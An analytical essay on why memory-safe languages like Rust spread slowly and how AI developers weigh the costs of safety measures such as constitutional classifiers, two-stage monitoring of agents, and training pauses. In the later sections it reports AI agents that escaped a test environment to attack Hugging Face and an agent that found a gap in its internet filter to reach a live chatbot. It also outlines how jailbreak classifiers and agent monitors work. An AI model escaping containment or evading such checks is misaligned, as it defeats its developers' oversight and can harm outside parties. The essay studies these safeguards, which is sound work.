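The costs for Bun and libgit2 cover only the use of the models, not the people who supervised them. The table also overstates how much AI saves, because the estimate of $1,000 a line is probably far too high for a plain translation. Bun's creator thought three engineers who knew the code could have done the job by hand in about a year. At $300,000 per engineer, the work would have cost less than $2 a line, so AI made Bun's rewrite perhaps five times cheaper, not 3,000 times.

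The time AI saved may have mattered more. Three engineers would otherwise have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for a year, and Jarred writes that the team would never have agreed to that. With AI, the rewrite began as an experiment meant to take a week.

AI also makes Rust easier to use for new code. The strict compiler that puts off beginners gives a model quick and precise feedback. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (nikomatsakis, 2026), a post by one of Rust's designers, argues that this makes Rust a good fit for AI, though the compiler can't check whether a program does what its author wanted. The post quotes a statement that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. They were probably writing much more code in other languages too, since TypeScript was growing even faster.

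Stenberg doubts that AI translation changes much for a project like curl. A model could copy curl because its developers had spent decades writing documentation and thousands of tests. They fixed about 200 bugs in the roughly three weeks that one rewrite took, and the copy has none of those fixes. Somebody would have to keep the copy up to date for years before users could rely on it.

This is a strong objection to copies by outsiders, but not to a rewrite by a project's own developers. Bun's team replaced its old code and kept working on the new version, so the rewrite didn't have to compete with the original.

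Microsoft's plans are more modest than many headlines suggested. In December 2025, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt wrote on LinkedIn of a goal to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030", at a million lines per engineer per month. Days later, according to Botmonster Tech, Hunt added that the work was a research project and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust. A Microsoft spokesman also denied any such plan for Windows 11.

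Microsoft has moved smaller pieces of code, including 154,000 lines of C++ that draw text, a job that took about six months. Hunt's rate was still not absurd, since Bun's creator translated code at nearly one and a half times that speed five months after the post. But few programs at Microsoft are likely to have tests that suit a rewrite so well.

### Ubuntu's command-line tools

Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, shows what can go wrong when a rewrite doesn't follow the old code closely. Its users rely on coreutils, a set of small tools for tasks such as copying, moving and deleting files. The standard GNU versions are in C, and developers have been fixing them for decades. Volunteers began writing new versions in Rust, called uutils, in 2013, long before AI could help much. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, made most of the Rust versions the default in October 2025.

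Canonical also hired the security firm Zellic to examine them. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic found 113 problems in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. Zellic rated seven of the 73 findings from the first round critical, according to its summary, quoted in Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026). Canonical published 44 of the problems as CVEs.

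None of the 44 is a memory error, judging by the descriptions that Funk (2026) lists in *uutils coreutils CVEs*. They are logic errors. The largest group involves a gap between two steps, as in this simplified code from a tool that installs files:

```rust
fs::remove_file(path)?;               // delete the old file
let mut new = File::create(path)?;    // create a file at the same path
io::copy(&mut source, &mut new)?;     // fill it
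```

Between the first two lines, an attacker with access to the folder can put a link at that path to another file, such as the system's password file. If an administrator is running the tool, it then overwrites that file. Every memory access in this code is valid, so Rust's checks don't catch the bug. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out that Rust's standard library makes the mistake easy, because its simplest functions look up the path again each time. C programmers more often open a file once and keep working with the open file.

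Other errors came from small differences between the Rust versions and the GNU tools. The command `kill -1` should have required the user to specify which program to signal, but the Rust version tried to stop every program the user could reach. The worst flaw, in the `chroot` tool, could let an attacker run code with full control of the machine. Logic errors can therefore be as serious as memory errors, even if they usually aren't.

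corrode lists nine memory errors in the GNU tools from 2021 to 2026, including several buffer overflows, and says that the Rust tools had none over a similar period. Funk, who helps maintain the GNU tools, replied on Hacker News with an example of a memory flaw in the Rust version. Another commenter noted that its developers had fixed the flaw long before Ubuntu adopted the Rust tools. corrode concedes that Zellic's failure to find memory errors in the Rust tools doesn't prove there are none left.

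The 44 logic errors in the new code can't be fairly compared with the nine memory errors on the GNU list, because Canonical had paid experts to search the new code, while the list gives only examples. The new flaws are also a temporary problem if the developers fix them and don't add many more. The developers had fixed most of them by the time Canonical published the results, but Funk still found three in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04, the version that Canonical supports for years.

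Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in that release because of the remaining gaps between steps, and switched to the Rust versions in Ubuntu 26.10. The uutils developers now also run the GNU tools' tests on their code. Those tests should catch many differences in ordinary use, but could easily miss an attack that works only if someone swaps a file at the right moment.

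## How fast the change went and what drove it

Firefox, Android and Linux had been using Rust for between four and nine years by late 2026, but C and C++ still made up most of the low-level code in each at the last count. Whether that is fast or slow depends on which part of the change one measures:

| Interval | Firefox | Android | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm to a remedy fit for low-level code (Rust 1.0, May 2015) | 43 years from Anderson's study, 27 from the Morris worm | Same | Same |
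| Remedy to first major use | 2.5 years (November 2017) | 5.9 years (April 2021) | 7.4 years (October 2022) |
| First major use to most new code | No count | Under 2 years for all safe languages; about 4 for Rust against C++ alone | Not reached after 4 years |
| Most new code to most of the installed base | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Depending on how you measure it, the software industry took 43 years to deal with memory errors, took two and a half years, or still hasn't dealt with them.

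Dating the remedy to Rust 1.0 is a judgement, though Watson and colleagues share it. Ada offered bounds checks in the 1980s. If Ada was good enough for operating systems, the first interval would be about 30 years shorter and the second about 30 years longer, which would make the industry look far more reluctant.

The October 2022 date for Linux makes adoption look earlier than it was, because only the groundwork for Rust was added then. The first drivers came 14 months later, and users waited longer. According to Ojeda, Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, had only just enabled Rust in its kernel in December 2025. Android's kernel also lagged behind the rest of Android. Vander Stoep reported in November 2025 that version 6.12 was the first Android kernel with Rust enabled, more than four years after Google announced Rust for the system's other low-level parts.

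Existing software has changed least. Firefox ought to be furthest along, since Mozilla funded Rust's development. An LWN reader, kelvin (2024, *Zig 2024 roadmap*), cited a count of 4.3 million lines of Rust in Firefox in February 2024, against 15.2 million of C and C++. In October, kelvin (2024, *Firefox is Rust based, right?*) gave newer percentages from the same tracker. Both put Rust at about 22% of the combined Rust, C and C++ code, seven years after Firefox's first major Rust component. In November 2026, Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, still listed C++ as 24% of all Firefox code, second only to JavaScript.

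Over 70% of the Android platform's code is C, C++ or assembly (machine instructions in readable form), according to Android's documentation. That figure was still on the page in July 2025, but it may be several years old. Rust made up 0.37% of Linux in June 2026.

Unless people rewrite old code, these shares change only as fast as new code dilutes it. Suppose that 70% of a system is unsafe and that the system doubles in size every six years, as in Google's simulation. If all the new code is safe, the unsafe share after t years is

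0.7 / 2^(t/6)

which falls below half after about three years. If 40% of the new code is still unsafe, the share is

0.4 + 0.3 / 2^(t/6)

which takes nine and a half years to fall below half and never falls below 40%. By the same reasoning, if Rust stayed at the one in eight added lines that it reached in Linux in late 2025, it could never make up more than an eighth of the kernel.

### A forecast that runs to 2047

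In February 2025, Watson and colleagues, 22 researchers and engineers from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft and Arm, published a timeline for the whole industry:

| Period | Mainstream products | Security-critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2027 | Leading companies widely use mitigations such as address randomisation | New designs begin to use Rust, CHERI or mathematical proofs |
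| 2028–2037 | New products increasingly have partial or full memory safety, while old ones keep their mitigations | Nearly all newly deployed systems are memory-safe |
| 2038–2047 | Nearly all newly deployed systems are memory-safe | Unsafe code survives only in a few long-lived devices |

The forecast is about whole systems, so Android does not yet meet it, even though most of its new code was already memory-safe in 2022. A phone that goes on sale tomorrow is a new system, but it will still contain a lot of old C++, and it would not count until Google had replaced or otherwise protected that code. Special hardware such as CHERI would count, as would a proof that the old code is safe, so the forecast doesn't require rewriting everything in Rust.

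Watson and colleagues assume "organic" adoption, in which current trends continue, people feel more urgency, and government and industry take years to agree on standards while the market still gives companies little reason to hurry. But the later periods in their timeline also rely on certification schemes, insurers and regulators that would make unsafe products more expensive to sell, so the timeline is partly a plan. The dates are best read as informed guesses, because they don't come from a statistical model and several of the paper's authors work on CHERI or Rust and want governments to act.

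In MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025), Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggested that the most important software in a fighter jet, such as its flight controls, could become memory-safe within about five years, while full adoption everywhere would probably take decades.

Watson and colleagues also listed developments that could bring the dates forward. Researchers might find a reliable way to convert old code automatically, or universities might train more people in safe methods. A major attack, coordinated regulation, demands from insurers or a success in one sector could push companies to move sooner.

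The biggest change since then has been in automatic conversion. In February 2025 they thought it "entirely unclear when (or even if)" research on it would succeed. Fifteen months later, AI translated half a million lines of Bun in 11 days. Android's 2025 figures on rollbacks and review time are the kind of success story they hoped for, although it is hard to show that another company switched because of those figures.

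The other items on the list have advanced less. The EU began enforcing its reporting rules in September 2026, but European law still doesn't require memory safety. The surge in flaws found by AI has put pressure on owners of old code, though it isn't the sudden shock to one sector that Watson and colleagues had in mind. There is no clear sign that insurers have started to demand memory-safe languages.

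They also named things that could stall progress. Governments might discredit a technology by requiring companies to use it before it was ready. This hasn't happened, because the US and its allies never made anything compulsory. Safe technologies might fail to reduce flaws, but Android's record suggests otherwise. AI might produce unsafe code faster than anyone could secure it. That is possible, but nobody seems to have counted how much new AI-written code is in C or C++.

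Watson and colleagues also worried that companies would put off the move to memory safety because they expected it to become cheaper, and warned that such delays could leave systems exposed for decades longer. AI has made these delays more likely. If the price of a rewrite halves every year, a company saves money by waiting a year, and can use the same argument the year after.

On balance, 2038 now looks late for well-tested software whose owners want to replace it, but not for makers of cheap routers, which had other reasons to wait besides the cost of converting code.

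### Who pays for insecure software

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design. They compared insecurity to air pollution. Someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet suffers only part of the resulting harm, because attackers can use that computer against other people. They cited the economist Hal Varian's example of a person who might spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying their files, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website.

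Liability can change this, as banks discovered with cash machines. In the US, a bank generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and blame the customer, yet they spent more on security than US banks and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

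Software makers were more like the British banks, because they had passed most of the risk to their customers. Watson and colleagues add that a company can truthfully say it follows the best practice in its industry, even when that practice is to write C++ and add mitigations. A court that asks whether the company took normal precautions may then find little fault.

Customers could in principle pay more for safer software, but they can't easily recognise it. Anderson and Moore explain this with George Akerlof's model of a market for used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. At that price nobody sells a good car, so only bad ones remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers have the same problem, and often even the maker doesn't know how secure its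 program is.

Companies also benefit from releasing software early, because customers reward new features and programmers write more applications for a system that already has many users. Anderson and Moore describe the resulting attitude as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and consider it perfectly rational in many markets. But by version 3, a company that started in C++ has to convert software that its customers already use.

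They also note that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, so adding programmers may make it less secure. This suggests that safe languages have an advantage the average flaw rate doesn't capture, because a compiler that rejects dangerous code sets a minimum standard for everyone on a project.

Some security technologies spread despite poor incentives, because a company could benefit without waiting for others. Anderson and Moore cite SSH and IPsec, two ways of encrypting connections, which companies could adopt for their own networks. Safer versions of the internet's address and routing systems spread more slowly, because they needed many organisations to take part. Rust resembles SSH, because a company that uses it can get fewer crashes and less rework even if its competitors stay with C++. CHERI is closer to those address and routing systems, because chip makers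 and software makers each have reason to wait for the other.

Google had particularly strong reasons of its own to act. Android's documentation describes millions of crashes a day in low-level code, most of which Google traced to memory errors. Users notice crashes even if they know nothing about security, and Google also had to pay to fix flaws and supply updates. A company that sells a device once and never updates it avoids most of these costs.

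The economic account explains the delay after 2015 better than the delay before it. Even a company that had to cover its customers' losses from every attack might have refused to make its programs run at about half speed, as SoftBound with CETS required. Once Rust had removed most of that overhead, poor incentives became a more important reason not to switch.

Anderson and Moore point out that many companies use the same software, so a single flaw can affect many policyholders at once. Insurers charge more for such risks or avoid them, so a forecast that they will encourage memory safety by the late 2030s may be too optimistic.

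### How programmers choose a language

Programmers usually have more immediate concerns than security when they choose a language. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) draws on records of more than 200,000 open-source projects and several surveys. In one survey, 1,679 people, 92% of them professional programmers, rated how much each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project.

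Open-source libraries ranked first among factors in language choice, with over 60% of respondents calling them a medium or strong influence. The next four factors were the need to extend existing code, whether the group already used the language, the respondent's familiarity with it, and the team's familiarity with it. Safety and correctness came tenth. Respondents at larger companies gave more weight to correctness, but also to existing code.

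This fits the slow start of Rust, which had few libraries, little existing code and few people who knew it. But the respondents answered in 2012, three years before Rust 1.0, and mostly found the survey through technology news sites. Many of them used Java or Python, which were already memory-safe, so their low ranking of safety doesn't show that operating system programmers cared little about memory errors.

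In the same survey, about 21% of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it. The rate was 29% among those aged 21 to 22, but 20% for ages 25 to 30 and 19% for ages 31 to 40. So companies can probably retrain C programmers rather than wait for a generation of them to retire, although Rust may be harder to pick up on the job than the languages in the survey.

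In an earlier paper, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2012), in *Socio-PLT*, discussed a simple formula that the language designer Erik Meijer had used:

chance of adoption = F(perceived crisis / perceived pain of adoption)

F is some function that increases with the ratio. People switch when the problem looks worse or the switch looks easier, and these perceptions matter more than the problem's actual severity or the switch's actual difficulty.

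Meyerovich and Rabkin found this too simple and preferred the work of the sociologist Everett Rogers, who asked, among other things, whether people can easily try an innovation and see its results. The results of safe languages are hard to see because the main benefit is an attack that never happens, and a small trial project might have had no serious flaws whatever language it used. Android's data on rollbacks were useful partly because they measured a benefit that managers could see within months.

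### Five explanations and the order of events

Lower cost, better measurement, major incidents, government pressure and backing from people inside large organisations could each explain why companies began to switch. A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates offer a first test:

| Possible cause | Key date | Before Firefox (2017)? | Before Android (2021)? | Before Linux (2022)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
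| Lower cost | Rust 1.0, May 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published counts of memory flaws | Microsoft, February 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Major incidents | Morris worm, 1988; Heartbleed, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government guidance | NSA, November 2022 | No | No | No |
| Inside backing | Mozilla, 2009; Google and Linux developers, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Government guidance came too late to explain any of the three, though the NSA published its advice only a month after Torvalds accepted the first Rust code into Linux. Companies might have anticipated the pressure, but there is little evidence that they did. The guidance could still have influenced those who acted later, such as Adobe and the C++ committee.

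Serious attacks on memory flaws had occurred since 1988, so incidents don't explain why companies switched in the late 2010s rather than the 1990s. OpenSSL's developers kept using C even after Heartbleed. Okhravi partly credits incidents for a change in attitudes, and compares a breach that costs billions of dollars with the $10 million that might have prevented it. That comparison persuades only companies that expect to pay for the breach themselves. Incidents may matter more for military buyers, who suffer the harm and also decide what to buy.

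Mozilla began using Rust before anyone published the 70% figures, and mainly wanted speed. Measuring memory bugs probably mattered more at Google. Its engineers started preparing Android for Rust around October 2019, eight months after Microsoft presented its count, though Google may have had similar figures of its own by then. Measurement also affected where they began. Android's memory bugs tended to be recent, so the engineers started with new code.

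In 2021, Google gave another reason for the move. Its tools were finding bugs faster than engineers could fix them, and in some projects known bugs stayed unfixed. Each fix also took time from the few people who understood the code. Staying with C++ therefore took more and more work, while switching became easier. Comparing only the speed of Rust and C++ would leave out that growing work.

Lower cost is the best-supported explanation, because the evidence for it isn't limited to the dates. Before Rust was available, Google used Java for most of the Android functions that apps can call, but kept the lower layers in C and C++. Google faced the same attackers in both parts of the system, and used a safe language where the cost was low enough. But low cost wasn't enough by itself, since Android and Linux took much longer than Firefox to adopt Rust.

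Inside backing may explain some of that difference, but it can't be tested properly from the dates, because every change starts with someone proposing it and people whose proposals failed leave fewer records. Meyerovich and Rabkin offer indirect evidence from public health. In a 1992 study of HIV prevention in several American cities, most people at risk already knew the facts, yet 31 to 49% had recently behaved very dangerously. Researchers trained popular customers of local bars to recommend safer behaviour to their friends, and dangerous behaviour fell by 15 to 24%. Programmers may likewise trust a colleague who has used Rust on their own project more than a report from the NSA, although choosing a programming language is a very different decision.

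The three cases also can't serve as independent tests of any cause, because each step made the next one easier. Google used Rust, Mozilla's language, in Android and then supported its use in Linux, where it welcomed the kernel's first Rust support in 2022 and planned to begin with drivers. The reasons that companies gave may also be incomplete. In 2021 Google stressed security and the overhead of sandboxes, but by 2025 it was also promoting Rust as a way to work faster, a benefit it could not have measured before it switched.

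Most likely, Mozilla's funding made Rust, a memory-safe language, efficient enough for low-level code, and counts of flaws helped Google decide to use it and choose where. Without that funding, Google would have had the same flaws and counts in 2019, but no mature memory-safe language for Android's lower layers. Its engineers might have created one, but Carbon, their later attempt at a successor to C++, was still not usable in 2025.

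## What safety measures cost AI developers, and which they have adopted

Rust spread after it removed most of the run-time overhead of memory safety. Whether AI safety methods could spread similarly depends on the burden they place on developers, which researchers have measured since about 2021, mostly as lower benchmark scores or extra computing.

The idea is slightly older. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

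Christiano said in April 2020 that research could lower the alignment tax either by designing new algorithms that are easier to align or by changing existing ones so that they become aligned without losing ability. In programming, Rust took the first approach and Fil-C the second. Christiano also distinguished alignment from competence, and expected the alignment problem to persist as AI became more competent. If he is right, ordinary commercial progress won't remove the tax.

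The following month, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) used two criteria to assess this burden. Training competitiveness is whether a team that uses the safe method to produce its system can keep up with rivals. As a rough test, a team with a reasonable lead should keep some of it after using the method. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if the method works, can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

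A method that doubles training time but produces an equally good model does badly only on the first test, while a filter that is quick to build but makes every answer more expensive does badly only on the second. Hubinger wanted proposals to pass both, because a company that builds nothing is safe itself but leaves AI development to others.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early measurement came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they turned GPT-3, a model that continued any text it received, into InstructGPT, which tried to do what the user asked:

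1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings.
3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the first model give answers that the second would rate highly.

The third step lowered the model's scores on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and translation from French to English.

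OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. In simplified form, the model then learned to maximise

predicted human rating − β · (drift from the model of step 1) + γ · (success at predicting the original text)

where β and γ set how much each part counts. The last term rewards the model for keeping its old skills. It reduced the losses on all of these tests, and the model even overtook GPT-3 at choosing endings, but it stayed behind on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β alone, to hold the model closer to its starting point, worked less well.

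The first and third steps of the extra training together used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, though this figure leaves out the work of the people who wrote and ranked the answers. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

So the tax was negative for most customers, and OpenAI had already made InstructGPT its default model in January 2022. Mozilla likewise chose Rust mainly for speed. InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence about whether developers will adopt a safety measure that customers don't notice.

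Later work found that the loss varied. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that benchmark scores fell in small models but not in large ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues that compared several ways to reduce the loss. The best was merging, which combines the internal numbers of different versions of a model. Even the better methods left a slight loss.

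### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined the effects of training a model first to reason and then to be safe. The first stage made the model better at reasoning but less safe, and the second restored its safety but made its reasoning worse. Of the two sets of safety examples tested, the one that made the model safer also did more damage to its other abilities.

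A later paper, *SAVeR²* (2026), turns this into a formula. If J(θ₀) is the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if the score did not fall.

If safety training lowers a model's score from 80% to 74%, the tax is six percentage points. This formula is clear, but it leaves out the computing used for the training, any harmless questions the model now refuses, and the weeks the work added before release.

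*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews some of the ways researchers have tried to lower this tax. One study found that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning did less harm. A method called RPSA identifies the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning and leaves them unchanged during safety training. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of medium difficulty, and finally uses rewards that a program can check.

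These experiments probably overstate how much performance a large developer loses to safety training. *Safety Tax* added safety training to a model that had already learned to reason, while a company that builds its own model can train for both at once and keep adjusting the balance. But companies rarely publish a version of their models without safety training, so outsiders can't measure the loss in commercial models this way.

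### Classifiers: from 24% to about 1%

A developer can also check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block those that break a written list of rules. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something dangerous. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of allowed and forbidden conversations that AI wrote from the rules.

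According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic tested the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its estimate of the added computing on 1,000 random exchanges from Anthropic's chat service. The developers counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) each classifier would have to read and write, and calculated the increase from the averages. The 23.7% is therefore an estimate of extra computing work on typical conversations, and an answer would not necessarily take 23.7% longer to arrive.

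Anthropic later estimated the cost at roughly 1% for conversations with Claude Opus 4.0. Over a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe looks for signs of danger in the calculations the main model already performs to write its answer, which adds almost no computing. Only the exchanges that the probe flags go to a full classifier, which accounts for nearly all of the computing used for checking. If a classifier adds 24% to the computing when it reads every exchange, it adds 1% when it reads one in 24.

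In the tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a two-stage system that combined a probe with a classifier resisted jailbreaks better than a small classifier alone, and used a hundredth of the computing. The probe and the classifier tended to be fooled by different things, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. This seems to be an exception to the claim in *Exstill* that each saving of this kind brings a loss elsewhere.

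Anthropic apparently didn't wait until the cost of the classifiers had almost disappeared before using them. It deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after publishing the 23.7% figure and eight months before publishing the two-stage system. The version it deployed may already have been cheaper than the first one.

The reason was that Anthropic had committed to stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and it could not rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. The cost still mattered later, because a company can afford to apply a measure with a 1% overhead to far more of its models and users than one with a 24% overhead.

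Other developers have adopted the general approach. *Exstill* reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen conversations. In July 2026, *HaloGuard 1.0* presented a constitutional classifier that anyone can download. It labels each prompt as safe or unsafe and names the rule most likely to apply. A small company that could not have built such a system can now add one, which also removes much of the effort and expense of switching.

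### Monitoring that costs 20%

OpenAI adopted a much more expensive measure in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Some of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There were also early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

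OpenAI already monitored some of its models during training. It then extended this monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every test in which a sufficiently capable model could use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. For Astra, it also monitored all other tool use.

The design is similar to Anthropic's two-stage classifier. Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. If the larger models find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

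OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. That is twice the slowdown that makers of C and C++ software would usually accept for a security add-on. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers.

eWeek treats the 20% as an increase in the cost of development, but that goes too far. OpenAI monitors the computing a model uses when it acts or answers, and much of the computing in development goes into other things, such as updating the model. The overall increase must be smaller, though OpenAI hasn't published it.

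In this case, a developer adopted a costly measure before anyone had made it cheap. It did so within weeks of an embarrassing incident, mainly to protect its own research systems. OpenAI has since added monitoring to the version of Astra that customers use, and *Exstill* describes the computing cost as significant.

### Pauses and delays

Some safety measures mainly slow developers down. They affect what Hubinger called training competitiveness, because a company that stops training gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

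OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its security. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, and many smaller jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

The improvements were not enough to keep an AI agent offline. On 20 September, while practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet, the agent found a gap in its internet filter and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

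OpenAI stopped that training run. Some days later, it also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported the wider pause on 26 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Some of the work may have restarted after 1 October, since The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) did not appear until 24 October.

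OpenAI also made some lasting changes. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI, its most advanced training ran without live internet access, and a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

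Anthropic slowed down later, without an incident prompting it. In August, it had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft.

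Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. This could cost the company more than the delay, because those employees would otherwise have been improving its products.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. But a company's position depends on how much time it loses relative to its rivals. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn. If both companies slow down by six weeks, the gap between them stays the same.

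Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, although a false claim would be risky because many employees know the company's schedule.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the announcement of the delay. The announcement also contained other plans, and share prices move for many reasons, so the rise shows at most that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster.

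### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI may advance, estimated how Anthropic's delay would affect the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts the median effect at only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic is delaying only one training run while its research continues. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks looking for better methods, and the next model will benefit from whatever they find.

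But the estimate covers only the delay itself. Anthropic mainly wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment, and the model doesn't measure how much safer that work will make the next Claude. A short delay could be well worthwhile if the company uses it to fix something important.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects these waits to have more effect than the pretraining delay, because they slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and looked at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything:

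| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because they come from the same model. Both also assume that companies apply the wait to every new model for years. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

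Many people who work on these systems think companies can't slow down much on their own. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

Amodei believes that competition can also encourage companies to adopt safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an incentive to believe this. The effect is also more plausible for a practice that costs 1% than for one that uses up half a company's lead.

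### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. They apply mainly to large developers, which in New York means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act", and the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", describe the main duties:

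| Law | Takes effect | Published safety framework | Reports of serious incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Required | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Required | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | Required | Every year from 2028 |

California also protects employees who report dangers, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

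None of the three laws prescribes a safety method. A developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but it decides whether to use classifiers, monitoring, pauses or something else. It could comply with all three laws without adopting any of the measures described above, if it hadn't promised them in its framework.

These laws still go further than the American guidance on memory safety, whose request for roadmaps companies could ignore. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can fine those that don't. That makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A pledge as vague as F5's, to use memory-safe languages "where appropriate", would be just as hard to break in an AI framework. The audits in Illinois may help with companies that break their promises, but probably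 not with vague promises.

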